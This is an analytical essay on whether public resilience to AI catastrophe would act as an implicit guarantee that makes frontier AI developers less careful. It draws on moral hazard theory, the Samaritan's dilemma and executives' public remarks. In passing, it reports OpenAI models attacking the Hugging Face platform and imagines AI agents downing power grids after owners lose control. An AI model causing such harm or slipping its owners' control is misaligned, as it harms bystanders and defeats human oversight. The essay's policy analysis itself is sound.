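# Public backstops and moral hazard: would societal resilience to AI catastrophe act as an implicit guarantee for AI developers?

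## What an implicit guarantee is and how public resilience to AI might resemble one

A backstop is any public arrangement, written or not, that absorbs losses private parties cannot or will not bear. Deposit insurance is an explicit backstop, with statutory rules and a price. Others are implicit and exist only as an expectation that the state will step in when a large bank fails or a river floods a town. Economists have long worried that people who count on such help grow careless, and the same worry now extends to AI. Governments can spend public money to help society withstand an AI catastrophe, for example through stronger cyber defence or stockpiles of medicine. If they do, frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) may take less care than if they expected to face the consequences alone. Whether they would depends a good deal on the kind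 of help and who receives it.

### Moral hazard and the unwritten guarantee

A driver who rents a car and pays extra for a waiver that covers all damage still doesn't want a crash, but a scraped door now costs them nothing, so they become more willing to use a tight parking space near the restaurant. Economists call this moral hazard, which means taking more risk, or less care, because someone else will bear part of the loss. It doesn't require dishonesty. In this literature, care means precautions that take money, time or effort and lower the chance or size of an accident. The driver could take care by circling the block for a wider space, and an AI developer might do so by testing for another month before a release.

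*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists insurers' usual remedies for moral hazard: deductibles, which leave the first part of any loss with the customer; monitoring; refusal to cover people who ignore safety rules; and risk-based pricing, which charges each customer according to the risk it adds. Trout works for a company that insures AI, and so has a stake in the article's larger argument that insurance can make AI safer, but the list is standard. Trout also points out that moral hazard tends to be worse when the policy covers harm to other people. A driver whose car is fully insured still has a reason to drive carefully, because a crash may injure them, but a developer whose model helps a stranger attack a power grid is much less exposed to the harm.

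An implicit guarantee is an unwritten expectation that the government will cover losses. Unlike ordinary insurance, it involves no contract, so the beneficiary pays no premium or deductible and faces no inspection. In *Implicit Protection*, the International Association of Deposit Insurers (IADI) defines it for banking as an expectation that the government will provide some form of protection if an institution fails, although no statute settles who would qualify, how much they would get or what form the payment would take.

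People form such an expectation mostly by watching what governments do. The Richmond Fed, one of the twelve regional banks in the US central banking system, publishes an estimate of the financial safety net that includes protection people probably infer from past official actions and statements. *Creating the Richmond Fed's Bailout Barometer* (Lacker, 2015) put the whole net, written and unwritten, at 60 percent of the financial sector's liabilities, or $25 trillion. The unwritten part came to about 25 percent of liabilities, or $11 trillion, according to *Richmond Fed Releases Bailout Barometer*, a note from CRFB, a budget research group. These figures are less certain than they look because they put a dollar value on a belief, but they show that an unwritten guarantee can be very large.

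The people who expect a rescue are often lenders. According to the Richmond Fed, creditors who expect the state to protect them put too much money into risky activity. A firm can therefore borrow cheaply and take on more risk even if its managers never think about a rescue. The effect is strongest for firms that look too big to fail, meaning that people believe their collapse would do so much damage that the government will prevent it. After the 2008 crisis, the Richmond Fed described that belief as a subsidy to borrowing and risk-taking.

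The guarantee is free because a government that charged for it would have to admit that it exists and say what it covers, and governments generally prefer to deny that they will rescue anyone. CRFB noted that existing fees generally did not cover the cost of the guarantee, though there had been several proposals to tax large financial institutions for that purpose.

### The Samaritan's dilemma

A government can end up honouring a promise it never made and may have explicitly disowned. The economist James Buchanan named this problem in a 1975 essay, reprinted as Buchanan (2025), *The Samaritan's Dilemma*. A helper who cannot bear to withhold help gives others a reason not to protect themselves. Raschky and Schwindt (2009), in *Aid, Natural Disasters and the Samaritan’s Dilemma*, present Buchanan's two versions of the dilemma as a game. The recipient chooses between high and low effort, and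 the donor chooses whether to help. The numbers rank the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with the donor's ranking first in each pair.

| Outcome | Active version | Passive version |
|---|---|---|
| Help, high effort | 4, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Help, low effort | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| No help, high effort | 2, 2 | 4, 2 |
| No help, low effort | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the active version of the Samaritan's dilemma, the donor does better by helping whatever the recipient does (4 against 2 if the recipient works hard, 3 against 1 if not). The recipient knows that help will come anyway, so they prefer low effort. The donor ends up with 3 and the recipient with 4. Sescon, in *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma*, works through the same game with the players taking turns and finds that it makes no difference who goes first.

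The passive version is closer to disaster policy. In it, the donor would most like the recipient to take precautions and need no help. If both players choose at the same time, there are two stable outcomes: the donor's favourite (no help, high effort) and the recipient's favourite (help, low effort). But in disasters, people decide where to build, or how carefully to test, long before anyone decides about relief, so Raschky and Schwindt treat the disaster case as one in which the players move in turn.

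When the recipient moves first, we can predict its choice by working backwards from the donor's response. If the recipient has made little effort and disaster strikes, the donor gets 3 by helping and 1 by refusing, so it helps and the recipient gets 4. If the recipient has made the effort, the donor prefers to give nothing and the recipient gets 2. The recipient therefore chooses low effort, and the donor ends up with a second-best outcome despite making no mistake.

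If the donor instead moves first and commits to refusing help whatever happens, the recipient gets 2 for effort and 1 for idleness. The recipient therefore makes the effort, and the donor gets 4. This works only if the commitment is binding, because everybody knows that a donor who merely announces a refusal will still face the same choice between 3 and 1 once the damage is done.

The best-known illustration comes from Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Suppose society would be better off with no houses in a certain flood plain, but that if houses are built there, the sensible course is to protect them with costly dams and levees. If the government could bind itself never to build the levees, no one would build houses there. Because it can't, people build, expecting protection once enough of them live there, and the government then provides it. Kydland and Prescott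 stress that this happens even when officials are not short-sighted, because refusing protection is useful only for influencing where people build, and the houses are already standing when officials must decide. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* gives a version with cash relief in place of levees, in which a promise to withhold relief may not be credible because the public has seen how officials behaved after earlier floods.

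In the flood-plain example, the government protects homeowners with levees and pays them nothing. The expectation of protection is enough to draw people in, so a guarantee need not involve compensation. Kydland and Prescott's result also depends on there being no law against building in the flood plain. Such a law would keep people out, whereas a promise not to build levees would fail because nobody would believe it. This is one reason why conditions on behaviour are so often proposed as a remedy for moral hazard.

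Buchanan's own explanation was more about character. According to an essay in the economics magazine ProMarket, he thought modern people had become too soft to accept the pain of refusing help and watching someone suffer now for the sake of better behaviour later. One can doubt this moral diagnosis and still accept the structure of the game, because the dilemma requires only a helper who would rather help than stand by.

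Buchanan's dilemma also requires that help take the place of effort. Sescon gives the example of a household that works a small farm for four hours a day and still falls short of food. If it receives more food than it lacks, it may cut back to two hours, but if it receives a tractor and training and has spare land, it may increase to eight. Only the surplus food produces the dilemma. The same distinction will matter for AI, since some public measures could replace a developer's own precautions while others could make those precautions more effective.

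### Four ideas that are easy to confuse

Arguments about AI and public backstops tend to slide between several mechanisms, all of which end with somebody taking too little care. They have different causes:

- Moral hazard is the general case, in which someone else bears part of the loss, whether by contract or by expectation.
- Charity hazard is the kind of moral hazard that comes from expected public or charitable relief, where no one has bought a policy.
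- Judgment-proofness is the condition of being unable to pay the full damages one might owe, and it dulls caution even if no one ever offers help.
- Risk compensation is behaving more dangerously because one is better protected, even though no cost has moved to anyone else.

In *The Demand for Flood Insurance*, testimony to a US Senate committee, Browne (2005) defined charity hazard more narrowly, as the tendency to go without insurance because one expects charity from family, community or government. Trout treats "charity hazard" and "Samaritan's dilemma" as synonyms. Separating them is clearer, much as Raschky and Schwindt separate the dilemma from moral hazard. The dilemma is that the helper cannot refuse to help, and charity hazard is how the other party acts in response.

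Judgment-proofness is the problem most likely to be mistaken for the effect of an implicit guarantee. A company can lose no more than it owns. If an accident does damage worth several times a developer's assets, others bear the excess, so the developer has little reason to prevent it. Trout notes that for firms with considerable assets this is relevant only to large catastrophes, which are the concern here. Such a developer would look under-cautious even if there were no government. If the state then pays victims the part that the company never could have paid, the company still owes the same amount. A careless developer alongside a generous state therefore does not by itself show that the generosity caused the carelessness.

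Risk compensation is harder to identify. Browne told the senators that flood defences can make people feel secure enough to build more on flood plains, and cited a survey of residents of Grand Forks, a city that flooded severely in 1997. When residents rated 18 possible reasons for having gone without flood insurance, trust in the dikes ranked second. This is suggestive, but choosing not to buy insurance is different from choosing to act dangerously. It is also not foolish to rely on a dike that lowers the risk. Risk compensation becomes a public problem when the extra danger falls on other people, or when people overestimate the protection.

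### What public resilience to AI consists of

Societal resilience is a society's capacity to prevent, absorb and recover from harm caused by a given level of AI capability and use. It takes that level as given, whereas most AI safety policy tries to change the models themselves or limit who can use them. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) compare this to the difference between building sea walls and cutting emissions in climate policy. They argue that controlling models will become less feasible as training gets cheaper and more actors can afford it, so society will also need to adapt.

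They sort measures by where each one breaks the chain from an AI system to the damage. Avoidance measures make harmful use harder or more costly. Defence measures are meant to stop a harmful use from succeeding once it occurs, and remedy measures reduce the damage if it does succeed. Their running example is a criminal who uses a language model to write convincing fraudulent emails to a company's staff, hoping to get at its files. The company can make its staff's contact details harder to find (avoidance), train them to spot such emails (defence), or keep misleading documents on its servers so that a thief can't tell which are real (remedy).

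This division works well for deciding how to reduce total harm, but less well for deciding who bears the loss. For terrorist cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, Bernardi and colleagues list compensation schemes, spare capacity and rapid repair plans together as remedies. But spare capacity reduces the loss, while compensation only moves it from one party to another. A study of incentives needs to separate the two, which leads to a slightly different division.

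The first kind of measure stops an attack from succeeding. A government might pay to find and patch flaws in widely used software, so that an attacker with a capable AI model finds fewer ways in. It might also require or fund DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check each request for sequences from dangerous pathogens. Someone who had learned from an AI system how to build a virus would then still be unable to order the DNA for it.

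Measures of the second kind limit the damage once something has gone wrong. They include emergency response teams, medical stockpiles, and backup systems for hospitals and power grids.

The third kind is payment after an accident, either as relief for victims or as a rescue of a firm, possibly the one that caused the accident. A rescue need not look like a bailout. Trout observes that favourable loans or government contracts, given to help an important industry recover, would also amount to a subsidy. A bail-in takes the opposite approach by making a failing firm's shareholders and creditors absorb its losses before any public money goes in.

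### Which measures change what a developer expects to lose?

The question is which of these measures, if any, lowers the loss a developer expects to bear. That loss is the chance of an incident multiplied by the part of the cost the developer would bear through damages, fines, lost customers and perhaps the failure of the company. It can fall because the harm becomes less likely or less severe, or because someone else covers part of the cost. The size of the expected loss is only a rough guide to behaviour, because a developer's incentive to spend more on safety depends on how much of its own loss the extra spending would avert.

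A rescue of the firm plainly lowers the developer's expected losses. Relief to victims lowers them only if it replaces damages the developer would otherwise have had to pay, which depends on liability law and on how much the developer owns. Patched software and a good emergency response may also lower the developer's expected damages, but they do so by reducing the harm. In Buchanan's game, the person who slacks also gets the help. After an AI-assisted attack on a hospital network, however, the help would go to the hospital rather than to the developer, which had decided what precautions to take.

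A drop in caution also doesn't settle whether a measure is worth having. Raschky and Schwindt model foreign aid as having two opposed effects on a poor country's safety from natural disasters. Aid directly improves protection, but it also gives the government a reason to provide less of its own. Either effect can be larger. In the same way, public cyber defence could make a developer somewhat more careless and still leave everyone safer, or the carelessness could cancel out the gain.

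There are three main views on whether public resilience to AI catastrophe would act as an implicit guarantee for developers. The first is that it would encourage risk, because developers who expect the state to contain and clean up their accidents will release models sooner and test them less. The second is that resilience is not comparable to a bank rescue, because a bailout pays the party that took the risk, whereas most resilience protects bystanders and leaves the developer as liable as before. The third is that the state already provides a guarantee. Trout calls the state society's de facto insurer of last resort and argues that it cannot credibly commit to leaving the victims of a major disaster without relief, or to letting a critical industry fail. If that is right, governments would not remove the guarantee by declining to invest in resilience, and they should consider what to charge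 for it.

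## The case that public resilience would encourage riskier AI development

Suppose a developer has built a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and its safety team wants two more months to test how easily criminals could misuse it. Waiting would cost the company sales, and a rival might release first. Releasing the model without the tests could lead to a serious attack, followed by lawsuits, lost customers and perhaps a government order to withdraw the model. If a public agency can contain such an attack within a day, the company has less to fear from skipping the tests and, under enough commercial pressure, may well do so.

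Public resilience can encourage risk-taking even if the developer receives no money, because it reduces the harm the developer can be held liable for. If public help gets a hospital running again within a day, the hospital has a smaller claim against the developer than if it had lost a month of records. The government can't easily limit its help to accidents caused by careful developers, because refusing would punish the hospital. In a bank rescue, the state can wipe out the shareholders while protecting the depositors, but a software patch protects everyone who installs it, and the developer benefits whether or not it deserves to.

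Resilience could also encourage risk through politics. Legislators who trust the country's defences have less reason to demand strict testing, and developers who expect lenient rules can plan for faster releases. On this view, better defences would raise the level of AI capability that resilience planners take as given, because people would accept more powerful models, and faster releases would offset some of the added safety.

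### What charity hazard in AI requires

Trout applies the idea of charity hazard to frontier AI. The article recommends that governments require frontier developers to insure against catastrophe, which could benefit Trout's employer, an insurer called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Trout says the company did not fund the research. The argument about charity hazard doesn't depend on the recommendation, since it starts from claims about how governments behave.

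Trout argues that charity hazard arises only if the catastrophic risks are large enough to force an emergency response. The government must also consider the industry important enough to the economy or national security to prop it up after a catastrophe.

Trout considers the first condition met until someone can rule out more of the dangers that experts describe. A criminal might use a model to help make a biological or chemical weapon. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, might bring down a power grid because a criminal told them to or because their owners lost control of them. It is hard to imagine a government doing nothing in either case, whatever it thought of AI companies.

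The second condition is more debatable. Trout thinks it is increasingly likely to hold, because US administrations of both parties seem to regard AI as critical to the country's future. In a later post, quoted in the Open Markets Institute's report *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, credited AI investment with half of US economic growth and warned that a reversal "would risk recession". The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists support the federal government already gives, including direct investment in AI companies, tax breaks for data centres and backing for a $1 billion loan to restart a nuclear plant that will power Microsoft's data centres. Both groups campaign against bailouts, and helping an industry grow is different from rescuing it after it has caused a disaster. Still, a government that has invested in an industry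 and credits it with half of economic growth has more to lose by letting it collapse.

Trout counts as charity not only bailouts and favourable loans or contracts for the industry, but also sending government teams to contain an accident and paying emergency relief to the victims. These last two are part of what people mean by resilience, and in both cases the government bears costs that the developer would otherwise have had to meet.

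This broader definition doesn't quite fit the two conditions. A government would send rescue teams after a disaster even if it thought the industry worthless, so containment and victim relief need only the first condition. Loans, contracts and bailouts also need the second, because they help the company itself. The argument that public emergency response creates moral hazard therefore depends less on politics than Trout's statement of it suggests. But it depends more on the law, because a developer saves nothing if the government bills it for the response.

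Trout raises this problem in discussing the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The responsible companies relied on the government's emergency services and funds while the oil was spreading, even if the government got its money back. Trout writes that a cursory look at the disaster suggests the government gave them rather little charity. But that reliance is worth something, because a company that had to keep its own ships and crews ready would pay for them every year, including years without a spill. If the state maintains them and charges only for their use after an accident, the company avoids that standby cost. The same would hold for an AI developer that could count on a public cyber response team and so never built its own.

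Trout notes that anyone who expects an AI accident to cause a regulatory backlash, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power, should think a bailout less likely, because the two are to some extent incompatible. A backlash seems more compatible with the other forms of charity. A government could contain an attack, compensate the victims and then regulate the developer almost out of business. Fear of that regulation might keep the developer careful even though it knew the state would pay for containment and compensation.

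Other points in Trout's article make the effect harder to predict. Trout finds little evidence that the major developers are judgment-proof in the traditional sense, so they have substantial assets to lose, and public help could save them a good deal. But Trout also describes the founders of technology start-ups as optimistic and overconfident, and cites research that people often treat very small probabilities as zero. Public resilience would change little for a founder who thinks a catastrophe won't happen, because that founder has no fear of one to relieve. The hazard is more plausible where somebody in the company, or among its lenders and investors, considers the worst case and expects the state to deal with it.

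### Requests for help with financing

Some people in the industry have talked openly about government support, though much of that talk has nothing to do with accidents. In the best-known example, on 5 November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a government guarantee could help AI companies pay for chips and data centres. The interviewer asked whether Friar meant a federal backstop for this investment, and Friar answered "Exactly", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* (2025).

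Friar explained that a backstop would make borrowing cheaper and would raise the loan-to-value ratio, the share of an asset's price that lenders are willing to finance. If lenders will finance 60 percent of a data centre, a company with $4 billion of its own can build one worth $10 billion. If a federal guarantee persuades them to finance 80 percent, the same $4 billion is enough for one worth $20 billion. The company can invest twice as much without risking more of its own money, while the guarantor guarantees the debt, much as in banking.

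Friar withdrew the remark later the same day, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure and that the word had "muddied the point". The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. He added that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad business decisions (Bloomberg, *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn't Want a Government Bailout for AI*, 2025). According to PC Gamer, he did see a case for the government to build a national reserve of computing power, but for the government's own benefit.

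OpenAI had by then made some requests in writing. On 27 October 2025 its chief global affairs officer, Christopher Lehane, sent a letter to Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Lehane (2025) urged the government to aim for 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity a year, about twice what the United States had added in 2024, and asked for several kinds of financial support:

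- The letter asked for a wider version of an existing tax credit for semiconductor factories, so that it would also cover AI servers and AI data centres. This would plainly have helped OpenAI.
- It asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers, with the aim of easing shortages of materials such as copper and of grid components such as transformers. OpenAI would have gained indirectly, from cheaper parts and shorter waits.

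The letter did not ask for loan guarantees for OpenAI's own data centres. OpenAI's side later stressed this difference, and PYMNTS quotes a reply calling the tax credit "super different than loan guarantees to OpenAI". The distinction is fair, but PYMNTS also relays a report that OpenAI had called in September for federal loan guarantees to help AI firms buy American-made chips on a large scale. That request is much closer to what Friar described.

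None of this concerned the cost of an AI accident. Tax credits and guaranteed loans could still affect safety indirectly, by letting a company build faster than its safety work can keep up. They could also ease the pressure on a company to rush out products to pay its debts. Critics of public resilience have neither effect in mind, and a company can want cheap loans without expecting anyone else to deal with the harm its models cause.

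### Growing too entangled to fail

A company might also obtain a guarantee without asking for one, by making its own collapse too expensive for everyone else. In a letter to the White House on 18 November, Elizabeth Warren (2025), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote that OpenAI may be pursuing "a deliberate strategy to entangle itself" with the government and the economy, so that the government would have no choice but to step in. She described a familiar pattern in which a firm takes on debt, makes risky bets and, when they fail, demands a bailout to prevent an economic crash. She also noted that OpenAI had lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025, more than three dollars for every dollar it earned.

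Warren's letter somewhat overstates what OpenAI had requested. It describes the company as seeking loan guarantees or grants under the Defense Production Act that could prop up its data centre investments, but Lehane had proposed using that law for manufacturers and for a stockpile of raw materials. The overstatement doesn't weaken the argument about entanglement, which rests on OpenAI's contracts with other companies.

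Warren (2026) set out those contracts in a second letter, this time to Altman. By January 2026 OpenAI had committed to spend about $1.4 trillion over eight years. It had agreed to buy $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft, which owned roughly 27 percent of OpenAI, and $300 billion from Oracle. The chipmaker Nvidia had promised to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which would fill its data centres with Nvidia's chips. OpenAI's partners had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centres for it, while OpenAI showed comparatively little debt. The partners would still owe that money if OpenAI stopped paying them.

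Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger* (2025) described OpenAI as so central to the AI economy that other companies and investors could be at significant risk. Matt Calkins, who runs the software company Appian, told Quartz that OpenAI was doing deals with so many partners that those partners would not want it to fail, and that Altman seemed to be trying to make the company too big to fail.

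OpenAI's contracts are weak evidence of its motive, because a fast-growing company that needs enormous amounts of computing power might sign the same deals without considering a rescue. But the motive hardly matters for moral hazard, since lenders who expect a rescue will lend at lower interest rates whether or not anyone at OpenAI intended this.

There are reasons to doubt that the government would rescue a failing AI developer, or that the developer's owners would gain if it did. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, argues that technology has no equivalent of too-big-to-fail banks and that failure is a defining feature of Silicon Valley. Leicht, in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, takes the ambition to become too big to fail more seriously. He compares OpenAI with the British East India Company, which Britain kept alive in the 1770s with huge subsidies because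 the company was too important to lose. But Leicht also warns that developers who overplay how indispensable they are could damage political support for AI as a whole.

A government might also save the technology without saving its owners. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning the two companies into public laboratories under democratic control if they fail in the financial markets. Shareholders who expected such a takeover to leave them with little would have no reason to welcome it. Customers and suppliers might still be protected, so they would benefit from some of the entanglement.

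Warren's argument concerns debts, and neither letter connects them to the harm that an AI model might do. But a large enough award of damages can also bankrupt a company. If the government could not let OpenAI fail over an unpaid bill to Oracle, it would probably find it just as hard to let OpenAI fail over a court judgment after a cyberattack. A developer that had become indispensable for commercial reasons would then also have some protection against the cost of its accidents. This is the most direct link between the financing dispute and AI safety, and it depends on the government keeping the company's owners and managers in place.

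### Expectations about catastrophe

Altman discussed catastrophe separately in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), an episode of the podcast Conversations with Tyler from 17 October. The economist Tyler Cowen noted that the US government insures nuclear power plants and asked whether AI companies would end up in the same position. Altman replied that when something gets big enough, the federal government is more or less the insurer of last resort, as financial crises had shown. Given the economic impact he expected from AI, he said, "I do think the government ends up as the insurer of last resort."

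Altman immediately qualified this, saying that the government would probably not write policies for AI companies as it may do for nuclear plants. Cowen answered that the government would inevitably be the insurer of last resort, but would be unwelcome as the insurer of first resort. Altman agreed, and later said, "I don't want them writing our insurance policies." They seem to be predicting government support more than requesting it.

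The episode's timing caused some confusion because Conversations with Tyler (2025) released it on 5 November, the day of Friar's remark. Gizmodo observed that an average listener might hear two OpenAI executives asking the government not to let the company fail. Altman tried to separate the two subjects in his post of 6 November. According to CIOL, he wrote that if OpenAI made mistakes it could not fix, it should fail and other companies would carry on. But he accepted a role for the state as insurer of last resort in a catastrophe such as a national-scale cyberattack driven by AI.

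Altman's distinction between commercial failure and national catastrophe is reasonable, but it doesn't remove the moral hazard. A company already has the strongest reasons to be careful about commercial failure, because its owners would lose their money. Altman expects the state to help in a national catastrophe, when the damage to others could far exceed anything the company would pay. Whether this expectation encourages risk depends on what the state would insure. If the state compensated the victims and then recovered what it could from the developer, the developer would gain little.

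Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, has expressed confidence based on humanity's collective response rather than on an insurer. In June 2025 the podcaster Lex Fridman estimated a chance of about 10 percent that AI would destroy human civilisation and asked Pichai for his own estimate. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, Pichai gave no number but said that developers must think actively about the risks and work very hard to manage them. He said that it is difficult to organise all of humanity around one goal, but that if the danger really were high, people would at some point unite to prevent the outcome. He called this "self-modulating". He thought the underlying risk was "actually pretty high" but had a lot of faith that humanity would rise to meet it.

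The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* severely criticises the remark in *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* It objects that a man who is racing to build a technology he considers dangerous hopes that other people will deal with the danger. The page also describes policymakers who assume that the companies have their systems under control, and people in the industry who assume that regulation will fix the problem. If each side relies on the other, both may do too little, even though no one has promised any financial support.

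That is a real possibility, but Pichai's words can be read more mildly. Saying that people respond to danger does not mean planning to be careless until they do. The response might also be strict limits on Google, which would give Google a reason to act earlier. The remark does show optimism about timing, because humanity can rally only against a danger it notices while there is still time to act. Public preparations for an AI catastrophe could make people more confident that there would be enough time.

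More recently, OpenAI has promoted its models as useful for public defence. In July 2026, after OpenAI models had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune (2026) that the world should aim to let defenders spend ten times as much computing power on securing software as anyone else, but he did not say who should pay. In a letter about what OpenAI calls a strategic compute shortage, Lehane urged Congress and the administration to ensure that the United States can deploy frontier AI for national defence, and wrote of giving defenders the strongest useful models.

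This matters for Trout's argument because public resilience could become a source of income for developers. If governments buy their cyber defence from the companies whose models make attacks easier, a frightening incident might bring those companies new contracts. The contracts would pay for a real service that might be well worth having, but a developer that expected them would have a little less to fear from an incident than one that expected only lawsuits.

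Statements like these show that some industry leaders expect governments, or humanity in general, to act if AI goes badly wrong, but not that this expectation changed any safety decision. Showing that would require something like an internal document in which a company shortened its testing because it trusted public defences, or a comparison of similar developers that expected different amounts of help. The statements by Altman, Friar, Pichai and Brockman are not evidence of that kind, and neither are Warren's letters.

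One later remark points the other way. In a September 2026 interview, Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), Altman predicted that companies like OpenAI would have to slow their releases so that their controls could catch up with what their models can do. He was under scrutiny over the Hugging Face attack at the time, and talk of slowing down doesn't prove caution any more than talk of insurance proves recklessness. A company could also slow down and still move faster than it would have if it had expected no help.

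## The case that the comparison with bailouts fails

A government that bails out a bank transfers the bank's losses to taxpayers without reducing them. When a public response team gets a hospital running again after an AI-assisted attack, it reduces the loss itself, and the developer receives no money. This difference can support much of the argument that public resilience would leave developers about as careful as before.

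### Who gets the help

A developer can take less care without taking too little. Economists usually set the right level of care at the point where one more dollar of precaution prevents one dollar of harm, whoever suffers it. If hospitals become much harder to damage, another month of testing prevents less harm than it used to, and the money may do more good elsewhere. A developer that had to pay for all the harm it caused would then cut its testing by roughly the right amount. A bailout, by contrast, gives the developer less reason to prevent an accident without reducing the harm the accident would do. A defender of public resilience can therefore accept that developers would take a little less care without conceding that they would take too little.

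Defences also cost money. If the government has to hire more response teams because of a company's models, and the company doesn't pay for them, it has no more reason to consider that cost when deciding what to release than Kydland and Prescott's homeowners had to consider the cost of the levees. Showing that the help goes to hospitals is therefore not enough to defeat the comparison with bailouts. The developer would also have to pay for the harm it caused and for its share of the defences, and at present it would probably pay for neither in full.

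Trout argues that market pressure disciplines companies fairly well when they harm their own customers, who can leave, but poorly when a catastrophe hits strangers. A hospital that never bought anything from the developer can only sue. Where lawsuits are a weak threat, the developer already takes little care to avoid harming the hospital, so better public defences can't reduce that care much. In the extreme case of a firm that could never pay damages, there is no such care to reduce.

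### Punishment instead of rescue

A developer might also expect a disaster to ruin it. The usual precedent is nuclear power. After the accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 and Fukushima in Japan in 2011, the American and Japanese nuclear industries faced a public and regulatory backlash that, according to Trout, severely damaged their profits and slowed their expansion. Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. These accidents and Chernobyl also strengthened successful anti-nuclear movements in countries that had no such accident, including Germany and Switzerland.

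Trout concedes that backlash and bailout partly exclude each other, and warns in the same article that an "AI Three Mile Island" could devastate the whole AI industry. Together, these points somewhat weaken the charity-hazard argument, because the more likely such an outcome is, the less a developer can count on the government to rescue it.

The American nuclear industry did become more careful, because plant owners realised that an accident at any one plant would hurt them all. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging details about both companies began to come out, and other plant owners pressed them to settle. The industry also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, grades their operators and relies mostly on peer pressure. The institute once got a plant owner's two top executives fired by leaking damning information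 to the federal regulator. Trout considers the industry unusually effective at policing itself, but thinks this probably depended on the threat of stricter regulation.

But all of this came after the accident. In 1975 Congress had already made every operator share the excess losses from a major accident at anyone's plant, but the operators didn't create an effective body to police one another until after Three Mile Island. If fear of a backlash works only after people have seen one, it won't do much to restrain an AI industry that hasn't had a catastrophe yet.

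A backlash also imposes costs on companies that did nothing wrong. Suppose one of five similar developers cuts corners and causes a disaster, and the government responds with rules that cost all five the same amount. The careless developer bears only a fifth of the total cost but keeps everything it gained by cutting corners. It would probably suffer more than its rivals from lawsuits and lost customers, but Trout still expects this free-rider problem to leave developers taking much less care than would be efficient.

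Public resilience might even weaken the punishment, because a backlash needs an accident that frightens people, and good defences would keep some accidents from growing large enough to do so. It's hard to say how much this matters, since a smaller incident can also do a company some harm. OpenAI faced increased scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026).

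### Would anyone need to save an AI company?

When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, almost all of the company's employees said they would leave for Microsoft. Albergotti uses the episode to argue that a technology company is a group of talented people, and that its failure usefully scatters them. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, made a similar point in November 2025 when he said there would be no bailout. He wrote that the United States had at least five major frontier developers, and that if one failed, others would take its place. If a failed developer can be replaced in this way, the government has little reason to rescue it.

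This is a good reason to doubt that the state would save OpenAI from its own bad investments. It is a weaker reason to doubt a rescue after an accident, because Sacks was imagining one failure at a time. A catastrophe could turn customers, lenders and regulators against every company that sells similar models, leaving no healthy rival to take over. Sacks also warned that a reversal of AI investment would risk a recession. The two statements are compatible if each company is dispensable but the industry as a whole isn't. In that case the government might offer cheap loans or contracts to the whole industry, and the company that caused the accident would benefit too unless officials excluded it.

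Albergotti includes a dissent from the technology journalist Shakeel Hashim, who thinks a backstop "is not as insane as it sounds". AI infrastructure is expensive and slow to build, and its returns are uncertain. Hashim argues that politicians who believe the country must beat China in AI to survive will naturally end up supporting public funding. His argument is a reason to protect the data centres, but not necessarily the company that owns them.

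However, if OpenAI had collapsed, its shareholders would have lost a lot of money, but many of its engineers and managers would have moved to Microsoft, so the failure would have been a fairly mild punishment for them. A company that others can easily replace also has more reason to hurry, since a few months' delay may be enough for a rival to take its customers.

### Sharing the same fate

A banker who ruins a bank can retire on the bonuses from earlier years, but a developer whose model helps someone release an engineered virus would be at risk from it too, along with their family. In the worst case, no functioning government would be left to compensate or rescue anyone, so moral hazard ought to disappear where the danger is greatest.

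This is partly right, but it applies only to the most extreme disasters. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, concentrates on the wide range of smaller accidents, which might cost anything from millions to billions of dollars. An attack could close a region's hospitals for a week without harming anyone who works for the developer. Public defences are also likely to work best against disasters of this size, so a developer could rely on them without putting its own people in much danger.

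Even in an extreme disaster, sharing the danger only gives people a reason to protect themselves and those they care about. An executive might accept a 1 percent chance of death in exchange for an enormous fortune and a place in history. That gamble might be reasonable for one person, but it would impose the same risk on billions of people who get no fortune.

Competition weakens the argument further. An executive who believes that a rival will release an equally dangerous model within months may conclude that waiting would lose the company its lead and hardly make anyone safer. If every executive reasons this way, they can all keep releasing such models even though they are frightened. As noted earlier, Sundar Pichai called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" while running a company that builds frontier models.

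Some developers aren't frightened at all. Trout imagines an idealistic founder who believes they have solved how to align superhuman AI with human values, dismisses the few outsiders who can see what is going on, and releases the system. This founder may love their family and still be wrong about the danger. The chance that at least one developer makes this mistake grows with the number of developers, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose each developer has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a catastrophic model safe, and one release is enough to cause the catastrophe. If ten developers err independently, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Real developers use similar tests and would often make the same mistakes, so the true figure would be lower, but still higher than for a single developer.

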